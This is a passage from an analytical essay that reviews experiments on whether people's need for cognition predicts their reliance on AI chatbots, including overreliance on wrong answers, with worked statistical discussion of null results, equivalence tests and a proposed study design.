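In that study, NFC again did not predict following the chatbot's answers (−0.18, *p* = 0.16), and neither did intelligence (0.09, *p* = 0.48), while trust predicted it strongly (0.92, *p* < 0.001). This analysis combined right and wrong answers, so it measures acceptance, not overreliance. Time pressure did not change any of these relations. The paper's main text has no separate NFC results for the third study.

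The abstract on the preprint page for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* nonetheless states that people lower in NFC surrendered more "across studies". That claim rests on two analyses of the pooled data. In one, right answers from the chatbot helped high scorers slightly less, and wrong answers hurt them slightly less (odds ratio 0.83, *p* = 0.032). The typical person's odds of answering correctly were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. For someone one standard deviation higher in NFC, they would be about 13 times higher. The odds ratios comparable to 0.83 were 0.69 for intelligence and 2.81 for trust.

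The other analysis covers only problems where people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, and it compares surrender with rejecting the answer and solving the problem. The odds ratios for surrender were 0.46 for NFC (*p* < 0.001), 0.37 for intelligence and 4.36 for trust. Someone with a 79% chance of surrendering would have a 63% chance if their NFC were one standard deviation higher.

It is unclear from the main text whether these models included all three traits together, so the NFC estimate may not be adjusted for the other two. The traits were only weakly correlated in the first study (between −0.19 and 0.18), which limits how much adjustment could change the estimate. On the log-odds scale, the NFC effect is −0.78 and the intelligence effect is −0.99. If the two traits correlated at 0.18, intelligence could account for at most 0.18 × 0.99 ≈ 0.18 of the NFC effect. Trust could account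 for at most another 0.28. If the models left both out, adjusting for them might weaken the odds ratio from 0.46 to about 0.73. Some relation would probably remain, but it could be much smaller than the reported one.

### Willing to think, or able to solve the problem

The more serious difficulty is that the outcome depends on ability as well as effort. Suppose the chatbot tells two people that the hammer in the drill-and-hammer problem costs $30. One is good at arithmetic and sees at once that the total would be wrong. The other spends ten minutes on the problem but can't set up the calculation, so she has no reason to doubt the chatbot. Only the first would count as resisting surrender, although the second made more effort.

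Shaw and Nave build ability into the measure by requiring a right answer after the rejection. This may also explain why NFC was unrelated to following the chatbot in the first two studies but clearly related to surrender in the pooled data. Here are some invented figures, whose averages match the real ones, for what people do after getting a wrong answer:

| | Followed it | Rejected it and got the right answer | Rejected it and made another mistake |
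|---|---|---|---|
| Lower NFC | 75% | 14% | 11% |
| Higher NFC | 71% | 26% | 3% |

The two groups follow wrong answers almost equally often. The odds of following rather than rejecting them are 3.0 in the first group and 2.4 in the second, a ratio of 0.82. The odds of following rather than *correctly* rejecting them are 5.4 and 2.7, a ratio of 0.51, because that comparison leaves out the last column. High scorers can therefore seem much less prone to "surrender" when they are hardly more skeptical and are mainly better at finding the right answer.

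The paper does not show whether the real data look like this. The pooled analysis is also larger, and the first study's wide interval includes an odds ratio of 0.46, so the real relation with following could be strong. But in the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, low scorers who didn't follow the AI's wrong advice also mostly made some other mistake.

Adjusting for fluid intelligence would not settle the matter, because a two-minute test measures it imprecisely and performance on the CRT also depends heavily on mathematical skill, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. A better design would first test each person on similar problems without a chatbot, then compare people with the same unaided score and different levels of NFC. The second and third studies gave each person only one unaided problem, which is too few for this comparison.

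The third study suggests that willingness matters to some extent. Random assignment to pay and feedback should have produced two groups of equal ability, but the group with pay and feedback rejected twice as many wrong answers. Some of the others must therefore have been able to catch errors that they let through. This shows that effort or attention can make a difference, but not that NFC measures who makes the effort.

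### Students with a programming assistant

Pitts, Rani and colleagues (*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, 2025) gave 50 computing students 14 Python problems, each with advice from an AI assistant. The advice was right on eight problems and deliberately wrong on six, with errors such as a faulty loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Because every student saw the advice, the experiment tested whether students accepted it, not whether they would choose to consult it.

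Students had responded to five statements about whether they enjoy thinking about programming, for example by working out solutions before asking for help. Those with a higher need for cognition on this measure rejected less of the right advice (a correlation of −0.31, *p* = 0.027). They also did better on a combined measure of following right advice and rejecting wrong advice (0.37, *p* = 0.008). But need for cognition did not correlate significantly with following wrong advice, the result that matters most for the miserliness account.

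Pitts and colleagues do not report that correlation. Because it was not significant with 50 students, it must have been between about −0.28 and 0.28, so the study could have missed a relation as strong as any in the larger studies. None of the other questionnaires that students filled in before the task predicted overreliance either, including those on trust in AI and programming knowledge.

The positive results have the same problem as the CRT. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher also did better on the combined measure (0.37) and rejected correct advice less often (−0.44). Someone who enjoys working out how code works has probably written more of it, and Pitts and colleagues did not control for either factor when they measured the other's correlations. The questionnaire is also narrower than the standard scale, so a student who loves philosophy but finds programming dull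 would score low.

The one clear result still fits poorly with the idea that people accept advice in order to avoid thinking. If they did, people who enjoy thinking should accept less advice, but here they accepted more of the correct advice and not detectably less of the incorrect advice.

### Advisers that keep being wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions that skill did little to help people answer. One was whether a helium balloon in a car moves forward or backward when the car accelerates (it moves forward). Students in the first experiment answered 49% of such two-option questions correctly, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an AI adviser instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was right on all, half or none of the first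 four, depending on the group.

In the third experiment, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer to a final question that the student had already answered correctly and confidently. When students had learned the right answer after each earlier conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded 67% of them, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly, so four wrong answers in a row did not make students noticeably more careful.

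The first three experiments, with about 670 students in total, measured NFC as one of ten parts of a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, which students filled in after the conversations. In an exploratory analysis of all three, each additional standard deviation of NFC was associated with a 3.9 percentage point lower chance of being persuaded (*p* = 0.005) and a 3.6 point smaller average shift in confidence toward the adviser's answer (*p* < 0.001). After correction for testing ten parts, the result for confidence remained significant (*p* = 0.009) and the result for persuasion narrowly did not (*p* = 0.054). No other part of the questionnaire had a result that remained significant. The fourth experiment, which compared AI advisers with human ones, did not include the questionnaire.

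This is better evidence than the CRT results that willingness to think matters, because knowing the subject didn't seem to protect people. Students who rated their knowledge of physics, logic and probability higher got slightly more questions right at the start, but they were no harder to persuade (*p* = 0.40). Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent argument takes effort, which people low in NFC may be less willing to make. However, self-rated knowledge is a rough measure, and the experiments didn't test intelligence.

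Another reason for caution is that the statements in this NFC measure describe a preference for *little* thought, so people who tend to agree with anything would score low on NFC and might also agree more readily with an adviser. This explanation is somewhat less likely because a general habit of agreeing should have produced relations with more of the other parts of the questionnaire.

The analysis also pools right and wrong advice. In the first two experiments, the adviser always disagreed with the student on the last question and was right about half the time. The statistical model controlled for whether the adviser was right, but the paper does not report whether high scorers resisted wrong arguments more than right ones. If they resisted both equally, they were more stubborn but no better at catching errors.

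### An AI that sometimes declines to answer

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* provides no evidence about need for cognition (NFC). Its 455 participants rated three NFC statements in the closing questionnaire, but the researchers collected these ratings for exploratory purposes, reported no result for them, and did not use NFC as a control variable.

Participants made eight financial decisions, such as how to invest $5,000, and chose an option each time before seeing the AI's advice. For some participants, the AI withheld its advice on two decisions. The advice was always sound, so nobody could over-rely on it. The researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions. Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53.3% switched if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38.2% if it had always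 given it. Among the rest, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%.

People who found the AI's advice more demanding to weigh up were less likely to follow it. The odds of switching were about 20% lower for each extra point on a five-point scale of burden. This is consistent with people avoiding effort, because in this experiment the participant's first choice was already filled in, so ignoring the advice was easier than weighing it up. When someone has no answer yet to a CRT problem, copying the chatbot is easier than solving it. Someone who dislikes effort should therefore accept less advice in the first setting and more in the second, so a study that measures NFC has to establish which option takes less work before it can predict how NFC will affect reliance.

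### Asking and catching errors

In the first study by Shaw and Nave, NFC predicted whether participants asked the chatbot (odds ratio 0.65) but not whether they followed its answers (0.74). This does not establish that NFC is related to uptake but not overreliance, because the two odds ratios are close and the second is so uncertain that NFC could easily be more strongly related to following than to asking. Trust in AI clearly predicted both.

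Even the evidence on asking a chatbot for help is mixed. Yu and colleagues found no significant relation between NFC and using a chatbot for small tasks, and the experiments with economics problems and phone contracts found none either. The type of task may explain part of the difference. CRT problems are puzzles, and someone who likes hard thinking may want to solve a puzzle herself but not mind asking for another word for "enjoy". The estimates are also consistent with a weak relation in all of these settings, and the second study's correlation of roughly −0.1 would be hard to detect in most of them.

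Results are mixed on whether people with a high need for cognition are better at catching a chatbot's errors. High scorers did better in Shaw and Nave's pooled data, but those data partly measure ability. The students' results show no detectable difference. Jones and colleagues found a small advantage for high scorers, who may also have rejected good advice more often. In the meal experiment, high scorers followed wrong advice more often than low scorers did.

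Asking the chatbot less is also a poor substitute for catching its errors, because people decide whether to ask before they know whether the answer will be right. In the first study by Shaw and Nave, the average person would adopt about 42 of every 100 wrong answers on offer and 50 of every 100 right ones. Someone one standard deviation higher in NFC who asked less, but was equally likely to follow the chatbot's answers, would adopt about 34 of the wrong answers and 40 of the right ones, avoiding eight more wrong answers but missing ten more right ones.

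## What null findings show about the miserliness account

In most of the experiments with an optional aid, people low in need for cognition (NFC) did not ask for help significantly more often than people high in it. A critic of the miserliness account could build an argument on this:

1. If people use tools largely to avoid effortful thinking, people who dislike such thinking more will use tools more.
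2. The NFC scale measures how much people dislike effortful thinking.
3. People with low NFC scores do not use tools more.
4. So people do not use tools largely to avoid effortful thinking.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt. The argument also applies only to uptake, the choice to consult an aid. Studies of acceptance disagree about the direction of its relation to need for cognition, so they don't offer a clear null result to argue from.

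### How close to zero

A study that finds no significant difference in tool use between low and high scorers has not shown that there is no difference. In *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant result. They estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles took the result to mean that there was no effect, and that only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the study had missed a real effect. None of the 599 stated how small an effect would have to be to count as negligible.

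The largest experiment in which NFC failed to predict uptake is the one with short tasks and an optional chatbot. Yu and colleagues estimated that each extra point on the five-point NFC scale changed the log-odds of using the chatbot by −0.07 (*p* = 0.50). A *p*-value of 0.50 means that the estimate is about 0.67 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about

0.07 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.10

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about −0.27 to 0.13, or 0.76 to 1.14 in odds ratios. Across that range, someone who would otherwise use the chatbot on 47% of tasks would use it on between 40% and 50% if they scored one point higher.

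That range includes no relation, but also one that many people would care about. On the best estimate, two people who score 2.5 and 4.5 on NFC would use the chatbot on about 49% and 45% of tasks, respectively. At the lower end of the interval, the figures would be 54% and 40%. Yu and colleagues chose their sample size to compare predicted with actual use, not to test NFC.

### How noise shrinks a correlation

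A relation also looks weaker than it is when researchers measure either side of it imprecisely. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, use a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *A* × reliability of *B*)

Reliability here means how consistently a measure ranks people, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a short NFC form, 0.85 is a reasonable figure. The reliability of a record of someone's tool use is harder to estimate, but Yu and colleagues' data give a rough idea. If everyone had had the same 47% chance of using the chatbot on each task, about 5% of people would have used it on all four tasks and 8% on none. The real figures were 17.5% and 20.7%, so some people were more likely to use it than others. A simple model that roughly fits these figures gives a correlation of about 0.3 between any two tasks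 and a reliability of about 0.65 for the four-task total.

That is reliability within one sitting, which includes things that may not last, such as already having the chat window open. A person's lasting tendency is harder to capture. Hedge and colleagues had students repeat seven well-known laboratory tasks three weeks later and found an average reliability of about 0.45, compared with 0.70 to 0.91 for a questionnaire on impulsivity. The table shows what happens to a true correlation of −0.20 between NFC and tool use:

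| Reliability of NFC | Reliability of tool use | Correlation a study would see | People needed for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.20 | about 195 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | −0.15 | about 355 |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.12 | about 575 |

With 498 participants, Yu and colleagues had roughly a 75% to 90% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.20, depending on which reliability estimate is right. They would usually have missed a true correlation of −0.10.

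Noise can inflate published correlations as well as shrink them. Hedge and colleagues point out that a noisy study occasionally produces a large correlation by chance, and that such studies are more likely to be published if journals prefer significant results. This may be why the correlation between NFC and effort discounting was 0.32 in the first study, of 50 people, but averaged 0.17 in later ones.

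### Equivalence tests

An ordinary significance test can't show that an effect is absent, but an equivalence test can show that it is smaller than some chosen size. Drug researchers developed the method to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. They decide on the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether they can reject effects that large in either direction. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen bounds.

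For the chatbot experiment, the 90% interval runs from −0.24 to 0.10, which corresponds to use on about 41% to just under 50% of tasks. If a difference in use matters only when it is at least ten percentage points per point of NFC, the bounds are 37% and 57%. The interval fits inside them, so the study is evidence that any relation is too small to matter. If a five-point difference matters, the bounds are 42% and 52%, and the study is inconclusive because the interval extends below the lower bound.

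The miserliness account doesn't specify how small a relation must be to count as no relation. For theories like this, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests setting the bound at the smallest effect that the study had enough people to detect reliably. Here that would be between seven and eight percentage points, and the result would count as equivalent to no relation. But this bound depends on how many people the researchers could recruit, which is unrelated to why people use chatbots.

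Narrow bounds need very large samples, so Lakens notes that usually only a meta-analysis can test them. Five experiments on optional aids give enough detail for a crude one: those with small tasks, economics problems and phone contracts, and the first two by Shaw and Nave, who gave people a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. Dividing each test statistic by the square root of the sample size turns the results into approximate correlations between NFC and use:

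| Experiment | Approximate correlation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks | −0.03 | 498 |
| Economics problems | 0.02 | 487 |
| Phone contracts | 0.11 | 136 |
| Reasoning problems, first study | −0.15 | 238 |
| Reasoning problems, second study | −0.07 | 485 |

The average correlation, allowing for real differences between the experiments, is about −0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.04. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different tasks, versions of the scale and statistical models, but it suggests that an observed correlation much stronger than −0.10 is unlikely. After correction for noise, −0.10 would become a true correlation of about −0.14 to −0.17. Low scorers may therefore ask for help slightly more often, but a large difference is unlikely.

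### Bayes factors

Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, recommends Bayes factors because they can distinguish evidence that there is no effect from a lack of evidence either way. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. By convention, a factor above 3 is substantial evidence for the effect, one below 1/3 is substantial evidence against it, and anything in between is weak evidence.

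To calculate one, researchers have to say what the theory predicts. One of Dienes's suggestions suits a theory that predicts a direction and a rough size. It rules out effects in the opposite direction, treats small effects as more plausible than large ones, and sets the spread to the size the theory leads one to expect. The result for the small-task experiment depends heavily on that expected size:

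| Expected odds ratio for one more point of NFC | Bayes factor | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (a weak relation) | 1.1 | No evidence either way |
| 0.65 (the estimate in Shaw and Nave's first study) | 0.4 | Weak evidence against a relation |
| 0.37 (a strong relation) | 0.2 | Substantial evidence against a relation |

The experiment is evidence against a version of the miserliness account in which dislike of thinking strongly separates users from non-users, but it provides almost no evidence about a version that predicts a weak relation. A large sample alone doesn't change this. Dienes and Mclatchie (2017), in *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing*, show that even a non-significant result from a high-powered study can fail to provide any evidence worth mentioning that an effect is absent.

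### A tendency that everyone shares

The argument also assumes that if people use tools to avoid effort, those who mind effort more will use tools more. This can be false even when avoiding effort is their only motive. Nearly everyone takes the elevator to the twelfth floor because climbing is hard work, so a questionnaire about enjoying exercise would not predict who does.

The inequality from the first section shows how this works for thinking. A person uses a tool when *k*(*u* − *a*) > *c*, where *k* is how much they mind effort, *u* − *a* is the effort saved and *c* is the tool's other drawbacks minus its other benefits. Suppose *c* is 3 and the effort saved is spread evenly from 0 to 10 over a day's tasks. Rosa minds effort more than most people (*k* = 1.2) and Sam minds it less (*k* = 0.8). Rosa uses the tool whenever it saves more than 2.5 units, which is 75% of the time. Sam uses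 it when it saves more than 3.75, which is 62.5% of the time. If neither minded effort at all, they would never use it.

Effort explains every use in this example, yet Rosa's and Sam's use differs by only 12.5 points. Researchers would see an even smaller difference between people with low and high NFC, because NFC correlates at only about 0.17 with how much people will pay to avoid effort. If two people were as far apart in NFC as Rosa and Sam are in *k*, we would expect their use to differ by about 2 points, which is well within the margin of error of every experiment on the subject.

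Many psychological effects appear in almost everyone but hardly distinguish one person from another. In one of Hedge and colleagues' tasks, participants saw a large letter made up of small ones and identified the large letter faster in both sessions, but the size of a person's advantage in the first session did not predict its size in the second (a reliability of 0). Hedge and colleagues explain that experimenters favor tasks on which people vary little because variation between people makes an average effect harder to detect, but correlations need that variation.

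Some versions of the miserliness account are about people in general, and others are about differences between people. The psychologist Daniel Willingham stated the general version, that "we think when we feel we have to, and otherwise avoid it" (quoted in Downes, 2016, *The brain in your pocket*). Barr and colleagues' smartphone studies tested the version about differences by comparing good and poor reasoners.

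Someone who defends only the general version can't dismiss a missing correlation with NFC and still cite the correlation between poor reasoning and time spent searching as support. Evidence for the general version has to come from changing how much effort a tool saves and measuring whether use changes. Some existing evidence fits this version. Yu and colleagues' participants used the chatbot on 57% of the harder versions of the tasks and 38% of the easier ones. But harder tasks also take longer and are easier to get wrong, so people may have wanted speed or a correct answer rather than less effort.

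### Whether the scale is the right measure

A defender of the account could also say that NFC is the wrong trait. The scale measures how much people say they enjoy thinking, but miserliness is a behavior, and a person may avoid thinking without knowing it. Keith Stanovich, as summarized by Shaw and Nave, divides deliberate thinking into two parts. The *algorithmic mind* is the capacity to process information, and the *reflective mind* covers a person's dispositions, values and awareness of their own thinking. NFC belongs to the reflective mind. A true miser has enough capacity for a problem but doesn't use it.

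Pennycook and others prefer performance tests such as the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) because they record behavior, but a wrong answer can reflect weak mathematics as well as unwillingness to think hard. Results from performance tests also don't support the prediction that people with lower scores use AI more. In the experiment with economics problems, students with higher CRT scores used AI slightly more, and in Shaw and Nave's studies, people with higher fluid intelligence did not ask the chatbot significantly less.

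A better measure might be how much people's scores rise once they know which answers are wrong. In the CRT study by Meyer and colleagues, the average rise was 1.2 points out of 8. This comes close to the definition of miserliness because it reflects problems that people had the skill to solve but at first got wrong. But it would probably be a noisy measure, because subtracting one score from another removes much of the real variation between people and keeps the measurement error of both. In Hedge and colleagues' first study, which included a test of ignoring distracting arrows, people's speed had a reliability of 0.74 in one condition and 0.66 in another, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40.

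*Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found that questionnaires predicted outcomes better than a behavioral task did among French students from low-income schools. One explanation it cites from earlier work is that questionnaires capture how people usually behave, while a task captures a single occasion. The NFC scale may likewise predict a year of chatbot use better than it predicts behavior on four small tasks in one afternoon. However, the surveys that asked about general use give little support to this idea, since Chang's correlation between NFC and offloading to AI was only −0.076 in a sample of over a thousand students.

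### Thinking about something else

People who enjoy thinking may hand over dull work to make room for interesting work. *Offloading under cognitive load* gives the example of a driver who uses a navigation app and can then concentrate on the traffic or talk to a passenger. If high scorers do this often, they could use tools as much as low scorers who want to avoid thinking. Suppose low scorers use a chatbot on 40% of tasks to avoid thinking and on 7% to take their thinking further, while high scorers use it on 30% and 17%. Both groups use it on 47% of tasks, so a study that counts only whether people sent a prompt would find no difference between them.

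Some of Yu and colleagues' participants used the chatbot thoughtfully. One summarized a story and asked for the chatbot's opinion of the summary, another tried to recall an Olympic diver who might have had brown hair, and a third broke a long sum into steps and asked about each. But 41% of prompts were copies of the instructions, and more than 81% of conversations ended after one exchange, so thoughtful use was probably too rare to hide a strong relation between need for cognition and reliance on the chatbot.

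The idea that low scorers use tools to avoid thinking while high scorers use them to think more has little direct support so far, and the experiment by Maisch and colleagues with German workers did not support it. It could also make the miserliness account impossible to test, because any pattern of use would fit unless researchers look at what people ask the tool to do and what they do with the time it saves.

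### Rival explanations

Four other explanations for tool use have support from the experiments:

| Explanation | Why people use the tool | What it predicts that miserliness does not |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | They think well of AI | An enthusiast for AI uses chatbots more, but not calculators or written notes |
| Confidence | They doubt themselves or trust the tool | Correcting a false belief about one's ability changes use, even if the task is just as tiring |
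| Costs and benefits | The tool seems the best choice once time, accuracy and effort are all considered | People choose a tool that takes more thought if it is faster or more accurate |
| Habit | They used it last time | Use continues after the original reason for it has gone |

Attitude to AI predicted use much better than NFC did in Yu and colleagues' first study, though the two coefficients (0.26 and −0.07) are not directly comparable, because participants rated attitude on a ten-point scale and NFC on a five-point one. A fairer comparison is between people about half a scale apart on each measure. Someone with an attitude score of 4 would use the chatbot on about 35% of tasks, and someone with a score of 8 on about 60%. Someone with an NFC score of 2.5 would use it on 49% of tasks, and someone with a score of 4.5 on 45%. One of the four attitude statements was about expecting to use AI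 in future, which is close to asking about use itself, but it predicted use slightly less well than the other three. Attitude still explains rather little, because it leaves open why some people think well of AI. One reason may be that it saves them effort.

There is strong evidence that confidence correlates with offloading, but weaker evidence that it causes offloading. In the event-planning experiment, a difference of one standard deviation in confidence, either in oneself or in the AI, was associated with about a fivefold difference in the odds of asking for advice. *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload* notes that adults often follow their beliefs about how hard a task is and how well they would do alone, even when those beliefs are wrong. A cognitive miser would have no reason to offload more because he wrongly expected to make mistakes.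 But when Grinschgl and colleagues gave students false feedback about their memories, it changed the students' opinions of themselves without significantly changing their offloading.

Miserliness is a special case of the cost-benefit explanation, in which effort outweighs everything else. Time seems to matter at least as much. Yu and colleagues' participants often gave speed as their reason, whether or not they had used AI. In an experiment on arithmetic, Thum and Papenmeier found that people relied more on a bot that typed its answers faster. After using the chatbot for two tasks, people were more inclined to think it saved time and went on to use it more, but their opinion of how much effort it saved did not change significantly (*p* = 0.28). Time and effort usually go together, so separating them requires tasks on which they don't, like some of those in Yu and colleagues' randomized study.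 The chatbot in that study lowered effort ratings on 17 of 24 tasks but made only six of them significantly faster and five significantly slower.

The same study that found the change in beliefs also supports habit as an explanation. People who had to use AI for two tasks chose it more often afterward than a control group who had filled in a personality questionnaire instead. People who had to work alone chose it about as often as the control group. If people used AI mainly to avoid effort, it is not obvious why using it for two tasks should affect their choices so much on the next two, which were just as easy for everyone. One participant explained, "I was already using the chatbot". However, sticking with the same tool for a few minutes is not a habit in the usual sense.

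### The defender's reply

The best defense of the account is that these rival explanations describe how a dislike of effort works. Confidence affects how much effort a person expects to spend alone, a good opinion of AI reduces the other drawbacks of using the tool, and habit saves the trouble of deciding each time. On this view, miserliness explains why people use a tool at all, and the rival explanations add who uses it and when. The general evidence for a dislike of effort is fairly good. In demand selection tasks, people choose the easier pattern about two thirds of the time, and in a memory task, people relied less on reminders they didn't need when researchers paid them for their performance.

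This position is reasonable, but the claim that people prefer less effort when everything else is equal is much weaker than the claim that they use technology *largely* to avoid thinking, which is the one people worry about. Other things are rarely equal. A chatbot is often faster, more accurate or more fun than working alone, and people who use it for those reasons also end up thinking less. To support the stronger claim, a defender would have to show that most tool use would disappear if tools stopped saving thought. If the account counts confidence, attitude and habit as forms of miserliness, no result of such a test could count against it.

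### A study that could refute the account

Researchers can test the stronger claim if they can vary how much thought an aid saves while keeping its other benefits the same. Suppose participants solve 20 reasoning problems, are paid for each right answer, and can open an aid with one click. On ten randomly chosen problems, the aid gives the answer immediately. On the other ten, it opens only after the participant has entered an answer, and then corrects any mistake. Both aids are right equally often, so they improve accuracy by about the same amount, but only the first lets people skip the thinking. Each problem stays on the screen for a minute, so neither aid lets anyone finish sooner.

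If people open the first aid on 60% of problems and the second aid on 50%, saving thought explains only about a sixth of the use, and the claim that people use aids largely to avoid thinking is wrong for this kind of task. If the second figure is 10%, the claim is not refuted. The researchers would have to choose a dividing line in advance, such as use falling by half. The aid should be a real chatbot that people are free to ignore. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw recommends this over showing people a made-up AI answer, because researchers can then see whether people open the chat, what they ask and whether they follow the reply.

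A study could test whether people offload in order to think about something else by letting participants choose between a puzzle and a short video while they wait for the next problem. If people high in need for cognition used the aid as often as people low in it but chose the puzzle more often, the two groups would have different motives for offloading despite their equal rates of use.

The same study could test the claim about differences between people. Before the problems, participants would complete the 18-item NFC scale, a questionnaire on attitudes to AI, and a set of choices that measure how much they value avoiding effort. Before each problem, they would rate their confidence and the effort they expected it to take. The account predicts that low scorers will use the first of the two aids more than high scorers, and that the gap will shrink when the aid no longer saves thought. Confidence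 should predict use of both aids.

To conclude that NFC makes no meaningful difference, the researchers would need to specify the largest correlation between NFC and use that they would treat as negligible. With a bound of ±0.10, they would need about 850 people for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the true correlation were zero. Giving each person more problems would measure use more reliably. If use on any two problems correlates at about 0.3, as in the small-task experiment, ten problems of each kind give a reliability of about 0.8. A true correlation of −0.20 would then appear as about −0.17, compared with about −0.15 for four tasks in one sitting. A second session a few weeks later would show how much of the consistency in use lasts.
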